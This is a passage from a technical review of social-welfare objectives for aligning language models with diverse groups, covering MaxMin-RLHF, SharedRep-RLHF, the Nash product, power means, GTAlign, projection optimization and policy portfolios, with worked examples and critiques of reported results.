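In their main test, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to predict survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. Over five runs, a squared-loss version of their method had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than the same training without group weights, and the countries' losses were closer together. The method shifted weight to two countries that the model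 had predicted poorly before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five, so a group can do badly for reasons other than being small.

Simulations with two groups support the same conclusion. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size worked nearly as well as the robust method. When the groups had compared different responses, the robust method usually did better than this weighting, but in some set-ups its squared-loss version overfitted and chose worse responses for the worst-off group than ordinary training did.

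The survey test doesn't force a tradeoff between countries, because every prompt names the country. A flexible enough model could learn the best answers for each country separately, and Ramesh and colleagues prove that the robust and ordinary objectives then have the same optimal policy. The robust method helps because a small model with limited training can't fit every group equally well. The method's loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, so the group with the highest loss isn't necessarily the one with the lowest reward.

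### When the worst-off group is also the smallest

The worst-off objective concentrates training on one group's reward model, which may have been trained on the least data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF fell as its share of the data shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the comparisons.

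MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model to one group's data alone. With N_u comparisons from group u, the bound on the reward model's error shrinks roughly as 1/√N_u. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is therefore about ten times as large as it would be if it had supplied all 10,000. Yet the groups may agree on a good deal. If both like short reviews, the majority's choices are also evidence about what the minority wants, but MaxMin-RLHF does not use this evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues find the method suboptimal at learning shared traits in this sense.

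In their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, the reward of response y to prompt x for group u is the inner product of φ(x, y) and B w_u. The language model computes φ(x, y), a list of features. The matrix B, shared by all groups, combines these features into a small number of traits, such as brevity, and the vector w_u holds the group's weights on the traits. The method fits B and all the weights together on everyone's comparisons. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the estimated rewards and trains the policy to maximize the result for the worst-off group.

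Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for every group that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of comparisons from all groups. This bound is too optimistic for very small groups, because if a group has made only one comparison, no amount of data from other people can reveal how it weighs the traits. Pooling everyone's comparisons does improve the estimate of B, which leaves each group with fewer numbers to learn from its own data.

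The experiments compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority wanted 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For the mathematics, both groups put 20% of the weight on a correct answer. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on detailed, guided reasoning. Automatic scores replaced human judgments throughout. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each trained model scored higher for the minority than a reference model trained on the true rewards.

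| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The SharedRep-RLHF abstract reports a gain of "up to 20%", which is the method's lead of 20.4 percentage points over MaxMin-RLHF in mathematics when the minority group supplies 5% of the data. This figure probably overstates the typical benefit. MaxMin-RLHF did much worse at a 5% share than at 1%, despite having five times as much minority data, which suggests an unlucky training run. It also beat SharedRep-RLHF at shares of 15% and 20%. Sharing traits seems to help when a group has very little data and can hurt when the group has enough for its own reward model.

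A longer version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), adds a dialogue test in which the majority was the worst-off group. The majority cared mostly about harmlessness, and the minority only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, switching from MaxMin-RLHF to SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's mean score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. The paper counts this as a success for the minority, but it lowered the worst-off group's score, which both methods are meant to maximize.

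Maximizing the lowest reward during training doesn't always raise it the most. *APPA* (2026) compares several ways of combining group rewards when training language models on survey questions from different countries. Training on the lowest group reward made the groups' results fairly equal, but the worst-served group was consistently worse off than under a method that adapts all groups' weights during training. Average results were often lower too.

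### Large losses for small gains

Even if the rewards are known exactly and training works perfectly, the worst-off objective replaces policy Y, (6, 6, 3), with Z, (4, 4, 4), so A and B each lose 2 for C to gain 1. The rule doesn't limit how much A and B can lose for C to gain a little. A policy that gave everyone 3.01 would also beat Y, although A and B would lose almost half their reward and C would gain only 0.01. The ranking would be the same if A and B were a million people each. In practice, fitted rewards have errors much larger than 0.01, so training could impose real losses for a gain that doesn't exist. Because the objective depends only on the worst-off stakeholder, it is also vulnerable to people who are insatiable, noisy or dishonest.

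Defenders can answer that some low rewards represent serious harm, which nobody should suffer for other people's convenience. This argument is persuasive when C's reward is close to such a level. But it supports setting a minimum reward at that level, whereas the worst-off objective gives C absolute priority even when everyone is far above it.

The rule can also waste rewards. It ranks (9, 9, 4) and (4, 4, 4) equally because the lowest reward is 4 in both. This matters whenever the model can't raise C's reward any further but could still raise A's and B's. Leximin avoids the problem by comparing the worst-off stakeholders first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on, so it ranks (9, 9, 4) higher. To train on it, a developer would maximize the lowest reward, hold it at that level, and then maximize the next lowest. Estimated rewards almost never tie exactly, so the developer would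 also have to decide how small a difference to treat as a tie.

For any two reward vectors, the equal-weight power mean gives the same ranking as leximin once p is negative enough. The smallest rewards dominate the sum, and where they are equal they cancel, so the next smallest determine the ranking. However, no single finite p matches leximin for every pair, and leximin violates the continuity condition that Cousins uses to derive power means. The first objection also applies to leximin. It still ranks Z above Y, and would rank 3.01 for everyone above Y, because the other rewards matter only when the worst-off tie.

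A finite negative p limits how much loss to others a gain for the worst-off stakeholder can justify. At p = −1, the power mean is 4.5 for Y and 4 for Z, so Y ranks higher. The worst-off stakeholder still has strong priority. Starting from Y, where A has twice C's reward, a small gain for C offsets a loss to A four times as large at p = −1 and 64 times as large at p = −5.

Power means with negative p also keep some of the worst-off objective's protection, because the mean can't exceed w_i^(1/p) · v_i for any stakeholder i. With three equally weighted stakeholders, this limit is 3 times the lowest reward at p = −1 and about 1.25 times at p = −5. At p = −1, a policy that gives C a reward of 1 and the others a billion each therefore ranks below one that gives everyone 3. Anyone who objects to unlimited sacrifices by the better-off may find this hard to accept too. The limit loosens as the number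 of stakeholders grows. With 1,000 equally weighted stakeholders, it is about 4 times the lowest reward at p = −5.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest another compromise, which minimizes a blend of the average loss and the worst group's loss. The equivalent for rewards is to maximize χ times the lowest reward plus 1 − χ times the average. This selects X when χ is below 0.4, Y between 0.4 and 0.5, and Z above that. Unlike a negative p, a χ below 1 lets a large enough gain for A and B outweigh any loss for C. The developer still has to choose χ, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to set it for a given application.

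## The case for the Nash product

Under the Nash product, large enough gains for some stakeholders can outweigh a loss for another, but gains and losses count in proportion to what each stakeholder already has. The logarithm of the power mean at p = 0 shows why:

ln M_0(v; w) = w_1 ln v_1 + … + w_n ln v_n.

The logarithm of the Nash product is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the stakeholders' rewards. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the policy that maximizes the product also maximizes this sum. Doubling a reward adds ln 2 to its logarithm, whether the reward goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. Equal percentage gains therefore count equally for stakeholders with equal weights.

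In the earlier example, switching from policy X, (9, 9, 1), to policy Y, (6, 6, 3), cuts A's and B's rewards by a third and triples C's. The product is multiplied by 2/3 × 2/3 × 3 = 1.33, so Y is better than X. Switching from Y to policy Z, (4, 4, 4), cuts A's and B's rewards by another third but raises C's by only a third. The product is multiplied by 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/3 = 0.59, so Y is also better than Z.

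At p = 0, no gain to others can make up for reducing a stakeholder to zero, but a large enough gain can make up for any loss that leaves them with something. Both properties are attractive, and no other value of p has both. At any p above 0, a policy that leaves someone with nothing can beat one that gives everyone something. At any p below 0, no gain to others can make up for some losses, even when the loser still has something left.

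### A guaranteed share for everyone

The Nash product also guarantees each stakeholder a minimum share of what they could have had. Suppose developers can mix policies, following one some of the time and another the rest. Let v be the values under the policy with the highest product, and v′ the values under any other policy. Mixing in a little of the other policy can't raise the sum of logarithms, so

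w_1 (v′_1 − v_1)/v_1 + … + w_n (v′_n − v_n)/v_n ≤ 0.

In words, no alternative policy gives a positive weighted average percentage gain. Network engineers call this proportional fairness. Since the weights sum to 1, the inequality becomes w_1 v′_1/v_1 + … + w_n v′_n/v_n ≤ 1. No term is negative, so each is at most 1, which means that v_i is at least w_i v′_i. With three equally weighted stakeholders, each gets at least a third of what a policy trained for them alone would give. The average objective can leave a stakeholder with nothing, and the worst-off objective can leave one with a tiny fraction of their best reward because another stakeholder's reward is hard to raise.

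Groups have a similar guarantee. *Maximum Flow is Fair* (2024) notes that, for votes with one winner, the Nash rule satisfies a condition called the fractional core. For example, if 30% of voters controlled 30% of the probability of choosing the winner, they could not use it to make any member of their group better off than under the Nash rule without making another member worse off. The paper also shows that this guarantee can fail when voters elect a committee, so it may not hold for a system that selects several items at once, such as the books for a reading list.

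Some other arguments for the Nash product are weaker. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), which maximizes the product of users' expected scores, cites a result that the Nash product limits envy when people divide goods. That result doesn't apply to stakeholders who share one policy, because they have no separate bundles to envy. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) points out that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same constant leaves the best choice unchanged, but this is true of every power mean. Only the Nash product leaves the best choice unchanged when the constant differs between stakeholders.

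### The bargaining origin

John Nash arrived at the product in 1950 by asking how two people should divide the gains from cooperating. If they fail to agree, they receive rewards d_1 and d_2, and the pair (d_1, d_2) is called the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the attainable outcome, with rewards v_1 and v_2, that maximizes (v_1 − d_1)(v_2 − d_2) while keeping both gains positive.

Nash derived the product from four conditions on a bargain between two people. The outcome must be efficient, meaning that neither person could gain without the other losing. If their positions are interchangeable, they must gain equally. Shifting or rescaling one person's rewards must not change the outcome, and neither must removing options the two would not have chosen.

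The proof starts by rescaling the rewards so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). If the two people can mix outcomes, no attainable outcome has rewards that sum to more than 2, because mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. If they could reach every pair of non-negative rewards with a sum of at most 2, their positions would be identical, so efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Removing the unattainable pairs from this larger set does not change the choice, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

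Critics most often reject the last condition. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected that under Nash's solution, new options that favour one person can leave that person worse off. Their alternative gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had.

Applying Nash's solution to AI training requires a disagreement point. The most literal choice is the reference policy, since a developer whose stakeholders can't agree could leave the model as it is. Nash's solution then makes every stakeholder better off than under the existing model, if any policy can.

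But measuring gains from the reference policy also preserves whatever advantages that policy already gives. Suppose it gives A, B and C rewards of (3, 3, 0). Their gains over that baseline are (6, 6, 1) under policy X, (3, 3, 3) under Y and (1, 1, 4) under Z, with products of 36, 27 and 4. X has the highest product, whereas Y would have it if gains were measured from zero, so A and B benefit from having started ahead of C.

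*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, instead uses each stakeholder's minimum reward for the prompt and mentions the reference policy as an alternative. The minimum doesn't depend on how well the existing model serves anyone, but it does depend on responses that no sensible model would give. If one stakeholder assigns −100 to an absurd response and between 0 and 1 to all the serious ones, their gains over the minimum from the serious responses range from 100 to 101. These gains differ by only 1%, so this stakeholder has almost no influence on the choice between the serious responses.

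Other methods use different starting points. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026), which assigns people to options, uses each person's expected reward from a random assignment. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first finds an equilibrium between several competing training losses, then maximizes the product of the improvements on it. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for language models that treats each training step as a new bargain between objectives, so failing to agree means leaving the model unchanged for that step.

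### A population split 70 to 30

Suppose a share m of people prefer response A and the rest prefer B. Everyone gets a reward of 1 from the response they prefer and 0 from the other. If the policy answers A with probability x, the first group's value is x and the second group's is 1 − x. Weighting the groups by size, the power mean is

(m x^p + (1 − m)(1 − x)^p)^(1/p).

For p below 1, it is highest where a small change in x helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other:

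m x^(p−1) = (1 − m)(1 − x)^(p−1).

Collecting the powers of x and 1 − x on one side gives

x/(1 − x) = (m/(1 − m))^(1/(1−p)).

At p = 0 the exponent is 1 and x = m, so the policy gives each response in proportion to its support. At p = 1 the objective is linear in x, so the best policy always gives the majority's response. The table shows the results for m = 0.7.

| p | Probability of answering A | Average reward |
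|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| −∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, defend proportional answers, though they don't use the Nash product to produce them. In their example, slightly more than half of the population prefers one response, and both pooled RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback give that response every time, so nearly half the people get nothing. If a few people change their minds, the policy switches completely to the other response, whereas under a proportional rule it would change only slightly. A proportional rule also limits manipulation, because a group that misreports its preferences can't get its favourite response more often than its share of the population warrants.

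Others see a 70/30 mix as a refusal to decide. Two people who ask the same question may get contradictory answers, and 42% of people get the response they did not want, compared with 30% if the policy always answers A. The mix is hardest to defend when one response is correct. If users ask about the safe dose of a drug, a model that answers in proportion to opinion will give some of them a dangerous answer. Kim and colleagues themselves include a setting that moves their policy away from proportionality and towards the response that beats every other in a majority vote.

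This objection is much weaker when a compromise exists. Suppose a third response gives both groups 0.6. Maximizing the Nash product means choosing the compromise 75% of the time and A the other 25%. The majority's expected reward is still 0.7, and the minority's rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The optimal mix includes any compromise worth more than half of each group's best reward. By contrast, the proportionality condition in Kim and colleagues depends only on people's first choices. Always choosing a random person's favourite response satisfies that condition perfectly but never produces the compromise.

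A policy that answers many questions can also divide them between the majority and the minority instead of randomizing. It could side with the minority on the 30% of questions that matter most to them, and give everyone who asks a given question the same answer.

Another objection is that the 70/30 result ignores how much each group cares overall. If the minority's rewards were 10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the average objective would switch entirely to B, but every policy's product would grow by the same factor, so x would stay at 0.7. People who trust the reward scales will see this as lost information, while those who suspect the scales are arbitrary will prefer that they not affect the policy.

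### GTAlign

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on √(UL), the geometric mean of a user-welfare score U and a model-welfare score L. The objective therefore combines the welfare of a user and the model, rather than that of two people with competing preferences.

Both scores are weighted sums that the researchers fixed before training. User welfare is 50% answer quality, 20% suitable response length and 30% a score that penalizes long reasoning, which keeps the user waiting. Model welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% suitable length, 20% correct formatting and 20% the quality of a payoff table that the model writes before it answers. In the table, the model estimates how well a direct answer, a clarifying question, or an answer with a follow-up question would serve the user and itself. It then picks one of the three.

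Zhu and colleagues give two main reasons for using the geometric mean (p = 0): it is zero if either party gets nothing, and it gives more weight to gains for the worse-off party. They also require the objective to treat the two parties alike and to rise when either one gains. They claim that, within the power-mean family, the geometric mean best fits these requirements and the needs of training. But the zero condition rules out only values of p above 0, and p = −1 meets the other requirements equally well for positive scores. Choosing p = 0 over negative values therefore needs a different argument, such as that the geometric mean allows large gains for one party to compensate for losses to the other.

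The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety prompts, with a larger model judging the answers. The table compares training on the geometric mean of U and L with training on their plain average. Each cell gives user welfare first, then model welfare.

| Test questions | Trained on the geometric mean | Trained on the average |
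|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.417 / 0.611 | 0.292 / 0.626 |
| Writing | 0.465 / 0.753 | 0.397 / 0.780 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.656 / 0.816 | 0.618 / 0.798 |
| Safety | 0.622 / 0.824 | 0.620 / 0.804 |

The user was the worse-off party throughout and did better with training on the geometric mean on all four datasets, though only barely on safety. This training also produced a geometric mean that was on average 7.2% higher than the best alternative objective achieved. The results for mathematics and writing fit the theory, since the user gained and the model lost a little.

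However, the model trained on the average also had a lower average on every dataset than the model trained on the geometric mean, for example 0.46 against 0.51 in mathematics. If both runs had fully optimized their objectives, the run trained on the average should have had the higher average. So some of the difference must come from how well training worked, not from which policy each objective favours. The geometric mean may give a more useful training signal, or the averaging run may have been unlucky.

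In a user study, three people rated the GTAlign model's answers 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a version that had only learned to imitate good answers. The study did not include the model trained on the average, so it can't show whether people prefer answers from a model trained on the geometric mean.

The method also departs from the Nash product in two ways. First, it applies the square root to each response separately rather than to expected rewards. Second, the paper describes the model as choosing the reply with the highest geometric mean in its payoff table, but the published training prompt instructs it to maximize the sum of the two payoffs. That prompt also allows negative payoffs, for which a geometric mean makes no sense.

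### When someone gets nothing

In the 70/30 example, a policy that must always give the same answer leaves one group with nothing. The product is then zero for either answer, so A and B tie under the Nash objective, and they would still tie if 99% of people preferred A. If one stakeholder gets nothing under every policy, all policies tie and the objective gives no guidance. Rewards near zero are also a problem, because tiny gains can offset large losses. Raising C's reward from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles it, which offsets halving A's reward from 9 to 4.5.

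The simplest repair is to add a small constant to every reward before multiplying. Zhu and colleagues do this for numerical stability, but the size of the constant can determine which policy wins. For example, one policy might give three stakeholders rewards of (9, 9, 0) and another (1, 1, 1). After adding 0.01 to each reward, the products are 0.81 and 1.03, so the second policy wins. After adding 0.1, they are 8.28 and 1.33, so the first wins. The constant determines how much the others must gain to outweigh leaving someone with nothing, so developers should choose it as deliberately as p. In the later version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to keep every value positive, and acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies.

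Another option is to limit each stakeholder's influence on training. A stakeholder's marginal weight grows without bound as their reward approaches zero, which can make training unstable. The step-by-step bargaining method in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* therefore keeps every objective's weight between a small minimum and a fixed maximum. This does not change the definition of the product, but when either limit takes effect, the training step no longer follows the bargaining solution.

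Gains measured from a disagreement point can be negative, and two negative gains would multiply to a positive number. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* prevents this by setting the product to zero whenever anyone falls below their disagreement reward. The disagreement point then works as a floor, because any policy that puts everyone above it beats any policy that puts someone below it. But every policy that puts someone below the floor scores zero, so an algorithm that starts with such a policy has no signal for how to improve it.

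Researchers who study how to divide goods often use a different rule, which first gives a positive reward to as many people as possible and then maximizes the product of those people's rewards. This rule can rank options even when none of them gives everyone a positive reward, but the people left out no longer influence the result.

Whether to correct for a zero reward depends on what zero represents. If it marks the least a stakeholder could reasonably accept, a policy that leaves someone there should rank last, and adding a constant to remove the zero defeats the purpose of the product. If zero is only where a fitted reward scale happens to start, the product gives that stakeholder a veto for no good reason.

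## Intermediate values, and how the outcome changes with the parameter

Some people defend the average, Nash or worst-off objective on principle, but few defend p = 0.5 or p = −1 that way, because it is hard to have a firm view about what such values imply. In the earlier comparison, where A has twice C's reward, at p = −5 a small gain for C offsets a loss to A 64 times as large. The factor is 2 at p = 0 and 1.4 at p = 0.5. Someone can be sure that 64 is too high without knowing whether 1.4 or 2 is right.

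Another approach is to compare the policies that different values of p produce before choosing. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, favour this because decision-makers then don't have to commit to one definition of social welfare in advance. The comparison also shows which disagreements about p affect the policy. In the earlier example, supporters of p = 0 and p = −1 would both train policy Y, while supporters of 0.2 and 0.25 would train different policies. With the 70/30 population, the best mix shifts gradually with p instead of jumping.

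### Consensus statements ranked at three values of p

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with real people of how changing p affects the outcome. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then wrote 16 possible consensus statements from each group's opinions. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, based on that person's written opinion. The system combined each statement's predictions with a power mean and selected the statement that scored highest.

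Changing p requires no retraining, because the system uses it only to rank finished statements. Bakker and colleagues compared the average, Nash and worst-off objectives, and participants rated their agreement with the selected statements on a seven-point scale.

The choice of p made no reliable difference to a group's average agreement or to the agreement of its least satisfied member. In the only comparison with a result that chance would not easily explain, the lowest rating in the group was higher for statements selected by the average objective than for those selected by the worst-off objective, even though the worst-off objective is meant to raise that rating.

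Bakker and colleagues suggest that averaging already helps dissenters in this task. In their main evaluation, ranking the model's statements by the average raised both the average and the lowest rating compared with leaving them unranked. On questions that had divided a group, this ranking produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% without ranking.

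Another possible explanation is that the 16 statements differed too little for p to matter, since they all came from one model that had learned to write consensus statements. The worst-off objective is also more sensitive to reward model errors than a group average, because it depends on a single prediction for each statement. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the available policies treat people very differently.

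Leaving out someone's opinion had a clearer effect. The model wrote some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without the participants knowing. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements about 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

### Avoiding a new training run for every p

Ranking finished responses works only if the model already produces good candidates for every value of p. More often, developers build p into the training objective, so each new p requires a new training run. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, try to avoid this retraining by reusing policies that the developer has already trained for single objectives.

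They start from a shortcut for p = 1 that Shi and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose a developer trains one policy π_i for each reward function r_i, using the same penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference policy. The best policy for r_i gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r_i(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

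π_1(y)^(w_1) × … × π_n(y)^(w_n) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((w_1 r_1(y) + … + w_n r_n(y))/β).

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards, so the developer can obtain it for any weights without further training. For example, if one policy chooses between two responses with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and another with 30% and 70%, the equal-weight combination chooses them with probabilities of 57% and 43%.

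This derivation depends on the objective being a weighted sum, so it fails at every other p. Xiong and Singh get around the problem by turning one nonlinear objective into a series of weighted sums. They choose a goal c and define a target set, which contains every reward vector whose power mean is at least c. For p ≤ 1 this set is convex, so any vector outside it has exactly one closest point inside it. The method then repeats four steps:

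1. Estimate the expected rewards of the current policy, minus the drift penalty, and average them with those from earlier rounds.
2. Find the closest point in the target set.
3. Take the gap between the two points for each reward, and scale the gaps to sum to 1.
4. Use the scaled gaps as weights, and find the best policy for that weighted average.

Suppose two stakeholders currently have rewards of (1, 4), their weights in the power mean are equal, and the goal is c = 3. The table shows the weights for the next round.

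| p | Closest point in the target set | Weights for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.50, 4.50) | 50% / 50% |
| 0 | (2.02, 4.46) | 69% / 31% |
| −∞ | (3.00, 4.00) | 100% / 0% |

For finite p, these weights are proportional to the marginal weights of the power mean at the closest point. The method thus uses the fact that, at any moment, training on a power mean is training on a weighted average. Xiong and Singh prove that a mixture of the policies from all rounds comes as close to the target set as any policy can, apart from two errors. One shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, and the other as 1/√M with M comparisons per objective, if the comparisons cover the responses well enough.

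A policy that comes closest to the target set also maximizes the power mean if c is the highest power mean that any policy can attain. The developer usually doesn't know this maximum. If c is too low, many policies reach the target set and the method doesn't favor the best of them. If c is too high, the method minimizes straight-line distance to a set that no policy can reach, and for p below 1 the closest policy may not have the highest power mean.

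Xiong and Singh trained three versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, one each to be harmless, helpful and humorous. They then combined two at a time over seven rounds, using a simplified version of the method that averages the weights instead of the reward vectors. At p = 0.5, they tested two pairs of objectives with five weightings each. In nine of these ten cases, projection optimization came closer to the target set than two methods with fixed linear weights and one that trained directly on the power mean.

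The comparison favours their method because it minimizes distance to the target set, which the two linear methods were not designed to do. The baseline that trained directly on the power mean was also at a disadvantage, because power means don't allow negative rewards. It replaced those rewards with zero, which left no training signal for improving a response whose reward was below zero.

The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is fairer, since both methods are designed to raise the lowest reward. For harmlessness and helpfulness, projection optimization reached a lowest reward of 0.03, against −0.14 for MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, it reached 1.10, against 1.15. By Xiong and Singh's own criterion, each method did better on one pair of objectives, although they describe their results as better.

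Projection optimization reduces the training required but takes more computation to generate text, because the combined policy needs probabilities from each single-objective model. That may be acceptable with three objectives, but it hardly would be with a separate model for each of a thousand stakeholders.

The method also has a version for groups that disagree about p. Each group sets its own weights, p and goal for the same objectives, and these define a target set for that group. Training then aims for the region where the sets overlap. A policy in that region meets every group's goal without the groups having to agree on p. In tests with two imagined groups, this version came closer to the overlap than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten cases.

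### A small set of policies for every p

Nobody can compare the policies for infinitely many values of p, however easy each one is to try. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, reduce them to a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. This is a different team from the one behind *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. A policy is nearly optimal at a given p if its power mean is at least a fraction α, such as 0.9, of the highest that any available policy attains at that p. The developer chooses α, which is unrelated to the α of alpha-fairness.

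Other researchers also build sets of policies. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn several fair policies because one policy trained for fixed preferences does not generalize to users with different preferences. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) describes portfolios for language models that cover every way of weighting the objectives, whereas Kim and colleagues cover every value of p.

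A finite search can cover infinitely many values of p because each policy's power mean never falls as p rises, and so the optimum never falls either. If a policy's power mean at some value a is at least α times the optimum at a higher value b, then the policy also attains at least α times the optimum at any q between a and b. This follows because the policy's power mean at q is at least as high as at a, and the optimum at q is no higher than at b.

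We can therefore bound an option's performance across a whole interval of p using only its power mean at the lower end and the optimum at the upper end. In the earlier example, Y has a power mean of 4.50 at p = −1, and the optimum at p = 0.5 is 5.44, which X attains. Since 4.50/5.44 ≈ 0.83, Y attains at least about 83% of the optimum at every p between −1 and 0.5.

The search can't begin at minus infinity, so with N stakeholders it begins at

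p_0 = −ln N / ln(1/α).

At p_0, a power mean with equal weights can't exceed the lowest reward divided by α. The policy that maximizes the power mean at p_0 therefore gives the worst-off stakeholder at least α times that maximum. The maximum achievable power mean is no higher at any lower p, so the same policy achieves at least α times the maximum at every p from p_0 down to minus infinity. With 12 stakeholders and α = 0.9, the search begins at p_0 ≈ −23.6.

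From there, a line search finds how far up the range each policy remains good enough:

1. Find the best policy at the current p, and set a = p and b = 1.
2. If this policy's power mean at a is at least α times the optimum at b, stop, because the policy covers everything from p to b.
3. Otherwise, find the optimum at the midpoint between a and b. If the policy's power mean at a is at least √α times that optimum, move a up to the midpoint. If it isn't, move b down to the midpoint. Return to step 2.

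The algorithm uses the final b as the next p, adds the best policy for that p to the portfolio, and searches again. It stops when b is 1.

The stricter test with √α also limits the number of policies. The search lowers b only to points where the optimum is more than 1/√α times the current policy's power mean. Each new p, except possibly the last, therefore raises the optimum by at least that factor. Let κ be the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. All power means lie between the smallest and largest total reward, so the optimum can't rise by more than a factor of κ over the whole range. If the search takes K steps, then

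(1/α)^((K−1)/2) ≤ κ, so K ≤ 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α).

Kim and colleagues write this as a portfolio size of O(ln κ / ln(1/α)), meaning at most a constant times that ratio. The bound does not depend on the number of stakeholders, but it is loose. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, it allows just under 90 policies, whereas no portfolio in the experiments had more than ten.

The bound requires every reward to be positive, and it depends on where zero is set. If rewards range from 1 to 100, adding 100 to all of them reduces κ from 100 to about 2 and the bound to about 14 policies. The power means are then closer together in percentage terms, so fewer policies are enough to reach the same α. A small portfolio may therefore mean that the choice of p has little effect on people, or only that the rewards start far above zero.

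### Three tests of the portfolio method

The first test simulated aid after a natural disaster. The stakeholders were 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differed in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. Each cluster's reward was the average of the fraction of its needs that the policy met and the fraction of all the aid that it received.

The second test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers by automated voice message. Health workers can also phone a limited number of women each week to keep them engaged, and the policy decides whom they call. The test covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks. In the third test, a simulated taxi served four routes, some harder than others, and could carry only one passenger at a time.

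The table gives the lowest fraction of the optimum that each portfolio attained across a grid of values of p. The quick version needs less computation because it optimizes only one policy for each place in the portfolio. It begins with p_0 and p = 1, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered. The last column is an average over portfolios with randomly chosen values of p.

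| Test | Policies | Line search | Optimizations in the line search | Quick version | Random values of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.921 | 0.888 |
| Maternal health | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

A few policies thus came very close to the optimum at every p. In maternal health, a single policy attained 0.924. In disaster relief, one policy attained only 0.706, but adding a second raised this to 0.904. The taxi results were less regular, and a portfolio of eight policies attained 0.87 against a target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this shortfall to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

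These fractions compare each portfolio with the best policy in a fixed collection, which contained 200 policies for maternal health and 10,000 for disaster relief. A portfolio can therefore score 1.000 even if no policy in the collection serves a certain group well.

The fixed collections also meant each optimization took little compute, because the search only had to look up the best existing policy. If each optimization were a new training run for a language model, 43 runs to find four policies would take far more compute than training for one chosen p. Kim and colleagues suggest starting each run from the best policy for a nearby p, which they prove is already close to optimal. The quick version needs four runs for four policies. In maternal health, it scored slightly lower than random values of p with portfolios of two and four policies, but higher at the other five sizes tested. Projection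 optimization might find the policies with less compute, but its errors would weaken the guarantee.

### Who gains as p changes

A power mean doesn't show whom a policy helps, so decision-makers need to see the rewards it combines. For the maternal-health programme, Kim and colleagues break down the results for a three-policy portfolio by the women's age and education. They compare each bracket's total reward with its reward under a policy trained on the programme's default objective, which counts every engaged woman equally. The three policies favour different brackets, so staff can discuss which women should get more calls without first agreeing on an exponent.

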